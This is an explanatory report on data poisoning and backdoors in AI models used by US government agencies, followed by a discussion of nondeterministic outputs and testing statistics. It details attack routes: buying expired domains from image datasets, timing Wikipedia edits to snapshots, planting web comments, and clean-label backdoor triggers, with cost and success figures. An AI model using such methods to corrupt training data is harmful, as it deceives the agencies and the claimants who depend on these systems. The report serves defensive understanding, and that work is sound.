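# Poisoned AI models and the security of non-deterministic systems in government

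## How government systems depend on models that learn from data

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. The developers choose a training procedure and data, and the procedure sets the numbers that determine what the program does with a new input. Chatbots, fraud scorers and image classifiers work this way. US federal agencies report thousands of uses for such models, from drafting memos to processing benefit claims.

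Attackers can tamper with a model through its training data, a route that ordinary software does not offer. By adding material to that data, they can change how the finished model behaves, and sometimes the change appears only when a particular word or circumstance triggers it. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Many models that agencies use are also non-deterministic, meaning that they can give different outputs for the same input, so an official who sees one strange answer may have trouble telling whether it came from tampering or chance.

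### How a language model gets its behaviour

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, typically billions of them. Before training, the parameters are random, so the model produces meaningless text.

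Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers text, mostly from the public web. At each position in the text, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If p is one in two, the penalty is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms); if p is one in a hundred, it is about 4.6. The procedure then adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model picks up grammar, facts, styles of argument and many errors. Developers filter their sources beforehand, but once a page is in the training set, the penalty does not depend on who wrote it or why, so a planted page counts as much as any other.

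A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. If someone asks it how to appeal a decision, it may produce three more questions, because web pages often list questions together. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model, adjusting its parameters in much the same way as in pretraining but on a much smaller set of example conversations. They usually also collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred one (preference training). They also give it tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass a test, and strengthen the behaviour that led to success (reinforcement learning).

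Once a model is deployed, its parameters normally stay fixed and only the input varies. The input includes the operator's standing instructions and the user's question. Often the surrounding software also looks up documents and adds them to the input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the software also lets the model run searches, send messages or operate other programs, the system is called an agent. A vendor or agency may also save conversations and train the next version of the model on them.

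Many government models are simpler than this. A predictive model learns from labelled records, such as past claims that investigators marked as honest or fraudulent, and then labels or scores new ones. It depends on its training data in the same way, although it is not pretrained on web-scale data.

### Why no one can review the rules

Suppose a household qualifies for a benefit if its income falls below a set limit. In conventional software, a programmer writes that comparison as a line of code. An auditor can find the line, check it against the regulation, see who changed it last and rerun it on a disputed case. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that administrators can trace an unexpected database result step by step, but may struggle to explain or reproduce the reasoning when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit.

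A language model that has learned the income limit does not store it in a single line of code. The limit is spread across parameters that also serve many other purposes, and a reviewer learns almost nothing by reading them one at a time. Reviewers therefore rely mostly on feeding in test cases and checking the answers, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try.

Conventional software can hide malicious behaviour too. Nobody reads all the code in a large system, and attackers have planted malicious code in widely used libraries. But in such software the malicious instruction exists somewhere as code, a patient reviewer can find it, and deleting it ends the behaviour. Models also lack the kind of guarantee that parts of cryptography have. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy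 of attacks, that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs. Engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

### What federal agencies run

The fullest public count comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects an inventory of AI uses from agencies each year. The 2025 inventory, released in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, which had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Estimates of growth since 2024 differ because they use different baselines. Global Government Forum reports an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses, while Brookings reports 69%, and its figures imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. Part of the growth comes from changes in what agencies report.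 NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had started listing research projects and had not changed its work much.

Use of generative models, which produce text or images, started low but grew faster than use of other models. At 11 agencies examined in the Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), reported generative uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

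Some of these systems directly affect people's lives. Brookings found that 17 of the Social Security Administration's entries, just over half, support service delivery and benefits processing. Across the government, agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", a label that depends on whether the output is the principal basis for a decision. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the information about risk measures that OMB requires.

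The inventory is a poor guide to how many people use each AI tool. It leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and most everyday commercial tools. The commercial tools are missing because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify off-the-shelf products in a consolidated list instead of describing each use. Yet these tools have the widest reach. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025.

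The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has gone further with GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its whole workforce. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini and passed one million unique users in two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026). In September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the Pentagon was expanding the platform beyond Gemini by giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok. Later that month, Graham (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week.

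Information from the public web reaches GenAI.mil in two ways. ExecutiveGov notes that commercial language models learn partly from publicly available information. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the platform's version of Gemini also checks its answers against stored Google search results, and that some service members worried about how those results might affect the integrity of their data.

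Members of the public now also use such models directly. America.gov, a White House portal launched on 29 September 2026, uses Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions about government services. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports plans to add passport renewal and Medicare enrolment. Both models are also on GenAI.mil. The versions may well differ, but a fault that entered either model during pretraining could affect both soldiers and Medicare applicants.

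On the day of the launch, President Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, so a system needs no particular level of capability for the term to apply to it. NIST's centre for testing commercial models, previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page. ExecutiveGov reports that the National Security Agency's centre is called the Super Intelligence Security Center.

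### Who controls the data

Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of agencies' deployed AI uses whose entries say who developed them. An agency can build or acquire a language model in broadly four ways, which differ in who chooses the data at each stage.

| Route | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Data the model reads in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Vendor | Vendor | Agency and its users, plus any web search built into the service |
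| Open-weight download | Original developer | Original developer, plus anyone who modified the copy before the agency got it | Agency and its users |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Vendor or original developer | Vendor or developer first, then the agency | Agency and its users |
| Training its own model | Agency, often from outside sources | Agency | Agency and its users |

A vendor has only limited control over the data in the pretraining column. It decides which web pages to collect, but strangers write those pages, and experimenters have planted a backdoor in a model with as few as 250 documents.

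Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so agencies can host one on their own machines. The chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office has recommended this as a cheaper approach, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. He added that foreign developers build many of these models, which restricts federal use of them. Hosting a model does not let an agency see the text it was trained on, since a developer can release the parameters and keep the data private.

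Training a model from scratch would give an agency the most control over it, but most cannot afford it. The Department of Energy is one exception. Its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* mentions the Genesis Mission, a program under which the department is building foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) for science, energy and security.

### An example: the benefits agency

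A hypothetical agency with a backlog of disability claims buys access to a commercial language model and fine-tunes it on several years of past claims, each paired with the caseworker's decision. When a new claim arrives, the agency's software finds the relevant pages of its policy manuals and gives them to the model with the claim. The model drafts a recommendation to approve the claim, deny it or refer it for closer review. A caseworker reads the draft and decides.

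This agency relies on three bodies of text with different authors. The vendor assembled the pretraining data, largely from text by people unknown to both the vendor and the agency. Claimants, doctors and employers wrote most of the text in the past claims, and a contractor may have cleaned and formatted the files. The agency's own staff wrote the manuals, which are the only text that comes close to fitting the traditional assumption that an organisation knows what is in its own system.

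### The vocabulary of attacks

Security engineers use the term attack surface for all the points where an outsider can put something into a system, change how it behaves or get something out. The attack surface of ordinary claims software includes its login pages, network connections and code libraries. The benefits agency's system has all of these, plus the vendor's web collection, the claims archive, the manuals and the file that holds the model's parameters.

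Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or alters examples. In model poisoning, as NIST strictly defines it, the attacker controls the model and its parameters. A supplier might tamper with the model before delivery. In federated learning, where many participants jointly train one model and send their updates to a central server, a participant might send a malicious update. People commonly use "model poisoning" more loosely to mean any corruption of a model while it is being made, including data poisoning.

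The strict sense is worth keeping because tampered parameters and poisoned training data need different remedies. An agency can catch some tampering with parameters by checking that the file it received matches the file the developer released. This check won't catch poisoned data that the developer unknowingly trained on, because the two files will still match.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or circumstance. If an attacker got enough doctored files into the claims archive, the agency's model might handle ordinary claims correctly but recommend approval for any claim that misspells a certain clinic's name in a certain way. Vassilev and colleagues observe that, among the attacks on predictive models in the literature, only backdoors require the attacker to control both the training data, to plant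 the trigger, and the live input, to set it off. At a benefits agency, an attacker can easily supply the live input by filing a claim. Even that is unnecessary if the trigger is a phrase that many honest claimants use, because they will set it off without knowing.

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Targeted poisoning aims at a few chosen cases, such as one person's file. Availability poisoning degrades the model until nobody can rely on it, which would lengthen this agency's backlog.

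How much an attacker can do depends on what data they can change and what they know about the model. A claimant writes the statement in a file, but a caseworker records the outcome, so a fraudulent claimant controls the text of a future training example but cannot directly set its label. Researchers call poisoning under that restriction clean-label poisoning. A corrupt employee, or someone at the contractor that prepares the archive, could change both the text and the label. If the agency had started from an open-weight model, an attacker could also download the same model and test the attack on it first.

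Poisoning attacks are older than chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues date the first ones to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Those systems learned from fairly narrow streams of data, whereas a language model learns from text that almost anyone can publish. This is one reason ExecutiveGov could point defence readers to 2025 federal guidance on securing training data.

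Several other attacks do not interfere with training. Evasion alters an input so that an untampered model misreads it, as when small changes to a stop sign lead a vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads while in use, such as a line in a claimant's letter telling the model to recommend approval. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data, such as a past claimant's medical details that the model memorized during fine-tuning.

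The policy manuals are the easiest material to put in the wrong category. The benefits agency's model reads them while in use but is never trained on them, so a forged page can distort its output only as long as the software keeps retrieving that page. A forged file in the claims archive changes the model's parameters during fine-tuning, and deleting the file afterwards does not undo the change.

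## Why the same input can give different outputs, and what that changes for security

A caseworker at the benefits agency could submit the same claim twice and get different recommendations, first to approve it and then to refer it for closer review. This can happen without any tampering. The software may have chosen between words at random, the vendor's server may have been busier during one of the runs, or the vendor may have changed the model between runs.

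### Random choice between tokens

At each step a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the formula, called softmax, that turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks the next token. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1.

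Suppose the agency's model is about to generate the word that gives its recommendation. The three tokens with non-negligible probability are "approve", with a score of 2, "refer", with 1, and "deny", with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "approve" is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between the scores, and higher temperatures narrow them.

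| Temperature | "approve" | "refer" | "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Because of rounding, some rows add up to slightly more than 100%.)

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below about 0.67 gives "approve", one between 0.67 and 0.91 gives "refer", and anything higher gives "deny". Many systems discard unlikely tokens before the draw. If the software kept only the top two here, "deny" would become impossible and the chance of "approve" would rise to 73%. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

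Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different token can change everything after it. Even if the top token had a 99% chance at every step, a 300-token draft would contain only top choices about 5% of the time. Often only the wording changes, but with an agent, a few tokens can change an action. Hydari and Iqbal describe a database query that selects records marked "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. At the benefits agency, that difference could drop every pending claim from a report.

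Random sampling is repeatable in principle. The "random" numbers come from an ordinary algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value (the seed). Hydari and Iqbal provide code that uses this to make two copies of GPT-2, a small older language model, write identical text. Some commercial vendors also let customers set a seed, but they may promise only to try to make outputs repeatable.

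Customers of newer models often cannot set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, which resells access to many vendors' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting. Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't either, and OpenRouter warns that a request containing a temperature will succeed but the setting will have no effect. A tester could therefore request temperature 0, get no error message, and wrongly believe that sampling was off. OpenAI's software seems less likely to cause this mistake, because users in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* quote an error message rejecting any temperature except 1. A table that users compiled in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, indicates that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, generally don't allow sampling settings. It lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when the customer turns reasoning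 off.

### Arithmetic that depends on server traffic

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but outputs can still vary because computers round when they add. They store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1,250. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of addition. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, but if it starts with 10^20, subtracts 10^20, and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

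A token's score comes from long sums. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and it divides up those sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Tokens for the same claim can therefore get slightly different scores on a busy morning and a quiet evening. If two tokens are almost tied, this small change can reverse their order. No text leaks from one user's request into another's.

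Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identified batch size as the main reason the same input can give different outputs. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. This was evidence against the view of many engineers that the variation came from the chip's parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

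The lab then asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the server's routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

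In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and then reran them in batches of changing size. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. Once one token differed, the texts drifted apart almost at once. The measurements suggest that a first difference is rare at any single token but fairly common somewhere in a long draft.

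Removing this variation slows the server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on another small model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, that builds on the lab's work. Gond and colleagues found that when just one of 11 simultaneous requests on a shared server needed a repeatable answer, using this mode cut output for all 11 from 931 tokens per second to 415. They suggest this slowdown may be why operators mostly use such modes for debugging.

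Their own system generates tokens at normal speed, rechecks them using a fixed order of addition, and rolls back only when the results differ. More than half of requests needed no correction. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites both projects as evidence that exact repeatability is a solvable engineering problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which opposes making models deterministic, gives more weight to the speed operators lose.

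An agency that hosts an open-weight model can make this trade itself. One that buys a commercial service depends on what the vendor offers.

### Changes to the model and its input

A vendor can also change which model handles a request. OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026 says that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. If the benefits agency used the shorter name in its software, OpenAI would decide which model that name referred to. Using a specific version gives the agency more control, but only until the vendor withdraws that version. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates for its older models and set 10 August 2026 for gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Anthropic's *Migration guides* cover moves to new versions in each of its current model lines.

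These changes are announced. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a provider can also change the hardware and software behind a model, which may alter its outputs slightly even if the parameters stay the same. After a change of model, the agency's old test results describe a system it no longer uses.

Sometimes the input has changed without the caseworker noticing. If someone updates a policy manual between two runs of the same claim, the model may receive two different inputs, so the answers can differ without any randomness. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that testers save the complete input and the results of any searches so they can replay a run under the same conditions. Those records also help investigators reproduce an incident later.

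### What a test can establish when outputs vary

Suppose the model makes a bad recommendation on a particular claim with probability p each time it runs. The chance of a good result is 1 − p, so the chance of k good results in a row is (1 − p)^k, provided that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, a single run will almost certainly look fine. A tester who ran the claim 32 times, the number of attempts in a published experiment on poisoned agents, would have about a 28% chance of seeing at least one failure. The tester would need about 300 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

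Agencies usually face the reverse problem of deciding how much a clean set of tests proves. If n runs produced no failures, the agency can find the highest failure rate, p, that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time. To do this, it sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 32 clean runs, the bound is still about 9%.

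Suppose the benefits agency draws 300 past claims at random, runs each one once and finds no wrongful approvals. The bound is 3/300, or 1%, so an agency that handles 50,000 claims a year could still wrongly approve up to 500 of them. Lowering that limit to 50 would take about 3,000 test claims with no wrongful approvals, and experienced staff would have to check the recommendation on every one.

If the agency ran one claim through the model 300 times, it would learn a lot about that claim and almost nothing about the others. A repeatable model either always fails on a given input or never does, so one run per claim is enough and testers can spend the rest of their time on new claims.

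The runs also have to be independent, which testers can easily get wrong. Runs that start from the same seed may repeat one another. At temperature 0, even a server whose outputs vary can give nearly the same answer many times. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs, so running the test more than once added no information about them.

Hydari and Iqbal advise measuring success rates over many runs when an agency expects outputs to vary. They also distinguish differences in wording from differences in action. For the benefits agency, two drafts that recommend approval in different words are the same result, but changing only "approve" to "deny" produces a different one.

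### A trigger that no test contains

These calculations work for random failures, which can occur on ordinary inputs and are more likely to appear the more often someone runs the test. A backdoor is a hidden failure that depends on a trigger, so repeating a test without that trigger does not help find it.

The backdoor triggered by a misspelled clinic name will never fire on a claim without the misspelling, no matter how many times the agency runs that claim. On a claim with the misspelling, it might fire 95% of the time, so a single run would probably be enough to reveal it, but the agency does not know which misspelling to try.

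The 3/n bound doesn't solve this. If the trigger appears in a fraction q of claims, and the model then makes the attacker's recommendation with probability s, the backdoor adds at most q × s to the overall failure rate. If one claim in 100,000 contains the misspelling, the backdoor adds at most 0.001 percentage points, even if it works every time. A random sample of 300 claims would have about a 0.3% chance of including such a claim. The agency's 1% bound would be correct but would give no assurance about what the model does when the trigger appears.

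After deployment, the attacker can change q. The bound applies to claims that resemble those in the test, but someone who knows the misspelling can file 50 claims containing it in one week. A trigger that many honest claimants use, such as a common phrase, is easier to catch because a random sample of claims will probably include it, though staff would still have to notice that the recommendations for those claims were wrong.

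Temperature can also hide a backdoor from testers who do include the trigger. Suppose the poisoning raised the score of the attacker's preferred token, but only to second place. With the scores used earlier, the model would produce that token about 24% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. An agency that tested at 0 to get repeatable results, then deployed at 1, could approve a model that misbehaves on almost a quarter of triggered claims. If the poisoning had raised the token to first place, lowering the deployed system's temperature from 1 to 0 would make the backdoor fire every time instead of about two thirds of the time.

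The same variation can lead staff to dismiss a real warning. Suppose a caseworker sees an odd approval on a claim that contains a backdoor's trigger and runs the claim again. If the backdoor works on 30% of attempts, the second answer has a 70% chance of looking normal, and the caseworker may well attribute the first to chance. Variation can occasionally help defenders too, because some backdoors make a model's output unusually consistent when the trigger is present.

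### Whether unpredictability creates the opening

A fully deterministic AI system can be just as vulnerable to poisoning as one with unpredictable outputs.

Suppose the benefits agency also uses a simple fraud scorer. For each new claim, it returns the share of the clinic's past claims that investigators marked as fraudulent. Staff investigate any claim that scores above 30%. One clinic has 40 past claims, 20 of them marked as fraudulent, so its new claims score 50% and staff investigate them all. If a corrupt contractor changes 18 of those 20 labels to honest, the score drops to 2 out of 40, or 5%, and every new claim from the clinic passes without investigation. The scorer makes no random choices, so rerunning a claim gives the same wrong answer each time.

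Real classifiers are more complicated, but attackers can corrupt them in the same way. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) note that a system's AI component can be as simple as logistic regression, which combines a handful of weighted factors into a score. They describe this kind of relabelling as a common poisoning technique and cite work showing that an attacker can plant a trigger through labels alone. They also reproduce an experiment in which researchers poisoned an image classifier so that it identified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. Such classifiers normally return the highest-scoring label, with no random draw.

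A system is vulnerable to poisoning when data determines how it behaves, so a model trained on data is vulnerable at any temperature. Randomness alone does not create this vulnerability. If the agency used a lottery program to choose 1% of claims for audit, nobody could predict which ones it would pick. An attacker might tamper with the program's code, but there would be no training data to poison.

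### Where unpredictability does weaken security

Some federal advisers nevertheless emphasise unpredictability. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is a framework for securing AI systems, written at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It argues that AI systems often behave non-deterministically, so assessors who rely on criteria developed for traditional software may overlook important threats. An assessor who is used to checking that an input produces one specified output has to decide what counts as a pass when it produces 80 different ones.

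Booz Allen, a contractor that sells security services to federal agencies, argues in *Securing AI* (2024) that organisations can rely less than usual on anomaly detection, which looks for unusual activity that might reveal an attack. It reasons that strange results are normal for systems that behave randomly by design. It adds that different answers to the same prompt multiply the error scenarios that security testers have to consider.

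For anomaly detection, arithmetic supports the argument, despite the commercial interest behind it. Suppose the benefits agency replays 2,000 old claims every week to check that its vendor is still running the model it tested. If the outputs are exactly repeatable, 10 changed recommendations are a clear sign that something is different. But if 5% of recommendations change by chance from week to week, the agency should expect about 100 changes, typically give or take about 10. Ten extra changes caused by a substituted model would be very hard to distinguish from that normal variation.

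*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites earlier work that used this kind of check, comparing deterministic outputs to detect whether a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. It also raises the possibility that attackers could use the variation in outputs to infer a provider's hardware, batch sizes or workload. That would be useful reconnaissance, but it would not by itself give them control of the model.

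Removing the randomness from a neural network would spare testers the repeated runs on each input, but it would not give them a list of triggers. Booz Allen mixes randomness with a separate problem when it says that engineers cannot assess every possible attack path because there is no decision tree to follow. A perfectly repeatable network has no readable decision tree either. Neither Booz Allen nor Kressel and colleagues attribute poisoning to randomness. Booz Allen classes it as an attack on training data, and Kressel and colleagues attribute the additional attack surface to AI's dependence on data and on learning from it.

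Random variation can also help an attacker who can try again. Suppose an ordinary fraudulent claim has a 1% chance of producing a recommendation to approve. If the claimant can resubmit it 32 times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one approval is about 28%, by the same formula that applied to the tester. A fully repeatable model would give the same answer to the same claim each time, but the claimant could still reword the claim and hope for a different result. The agency can counter this without changing the model by limiting resubmissions and showing the caseworker every earlier recommendation on the claim.

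## How corrupted data reaches a model

Poisoned text has no effect until a model trains on it or reads it. In much of the early research on poisoning, researchers assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and measured the damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could get data into the datasets that developers use, both of which depend on timing.

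### Buying addresses that a dataset still lists

Some datasets are too large for their maintainers to distribute, or contain material the maintainers have no right to copy. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, takes up several hundred terabytes. Its maintainers instead publish a list that pairs each caption with the web address of its image, and developers download the images themselves. A developer who uses a two-year-old list gets whatever those addresses return on the day of the download.

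The holder of a web domain must pay a regular fee to keep it. If the payments stop, anyone can register the domain and serve a different picture from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's maintainers saw one image and the developer receives another. The attacker cannot alter the captions, because they are stored in the published list, but can search the list for useful ones and buy the expired domains that hosted their images.

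To estimate the cost, the researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets, checked which had expired and were for sale, and ranked them by images per dollar. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. In COYO-700M, the same amount would have bought control of 0.1% on the day the list came out, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to compile. The cheapest 0.01% of COYO-700M or LAION-400M cost about $60 a year, which in LAION-400M would have bought control of about 40,000 images.

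Buying old domains only works as an attack if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They returned an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. After filtering out ordinary web crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have corrupted.

Researchers tested the effect of corrupted data on their own computers by replacing 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and training an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second version, meant to make a safety filter label a harmless picture as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time.

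The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack. In one dataset, they found only one domain that had changed both its owner and its images, and it belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. They saw nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, though they could inspect only a sample of its altered images.

Several dataset maintainers have since added hashes, short codes that let a downloader reject an altered image. By the time Carlini and colleagues revised the paper, six datasets had them, and the most popular download program could check them. The check is optional, and it also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, mostly because websites resize and recompress their pictures. Three datasets released after the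 paper's first version had no hashes.

Whoever downloads the images is best placed to notice the attack. An agency that trains its own image classifier from such a list can run the check itself, but an agency that buys a finished classifier relies on the vendor to have run it.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and publishes complete copies instead. The English edition starts a new copy on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps whatever was on a page when the copying program reached it. Frontrunning poisoning means making a malicious edit shortly before that moment.

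An attacker can work out when the moment will come. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes the start time of each snapshot. The program then goes through the articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed, so an article's place in the last snapshot predicts its place in the next:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_i is the time when the program will copy article i, and t_0 is the time when the snapshot starts. The terms marked "prev" are the same times for the previous snapshot. If the program reached an article nine hours after the previous snapshot started, the attacker should expect it to reach that article about nine hours after the next one starts.

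Carlini and colleagues found that most of these predicted copying times were right to within about 30 minutes. The true copying times were uncertain by about as much, so the researchers assumed an attacker could predict the time to within an hour. About 32% of the edits that Wikipedia's editors reversed had stayed up for more than an hour. The researchers made no edits themselves, but they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, after allowing for edits that would arrive too late.

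*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued with Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, gives this 6.5% figure as the most that an attacker could poison. The figure is an estimate and not quite a maximum. Carlini and colleagues made cautious assumptions about timing but ignored Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive accounts, which they expected to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. However, an attacker interested in 20 particular articles could keep trying and would not need to poison 6.5% of the encyclopaedia. Smaller editions are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages the researchers examined, 22 were more exposed than English, with an estimate as high as 25.3% for one.

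The attack requires little more than the time to make the edits. Wikipedia's volunteers are the most likely to notice, but an edit may already be in the published copy by the time they reverse it. Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem and suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be included. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and FBI still described the snapshots as running at known times.

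### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for pretraining language models, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Almost all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many of those pages let strangers post comments, so Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set.

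They scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies, they replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers about 38 words long, then ran the pages through software that the makers of Dolma 3 used. The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters for language and quality then passed 5.5% of the pages that were left. Multiplying these shares gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

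0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. On the same figures, an attacker who first picked out the pages with comments would need to post only about 6,300 times, which an automated program could do easily. Spam protection on real sites would raise that number. Graf and colleagues tested their posting programs only on private copies of WordPress with default settings that allowed anonymous comments, and posted nothing on live websites.

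As they point out, 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes, but an attacker would have to try to poison every page in the archive to reach that share. The 6,300 comments seem a more useful measure of the danger.

Some outside material never reaches the model. Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load, so text that an attacker places in an advertisement does not enter the training set. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the strange strings typical of some attacks but kept about two thirds of planted false claims.

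Corrupted data that reaches a training set may not have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, it raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. That model had 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on clean examples, its preference was 2.6 percentage points higher than that of an unpoisoned model.

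A website's owner has the best chance of noticing a poisoned comment, and may delete it as spam. Developers' filters usually judge a page as a whole, so a short poisoned comment can pass because the article above it is good. Developers also have no trusted original to compare the page with, since web pages change all the time for innocent reasons.

### Models that someone else has modified

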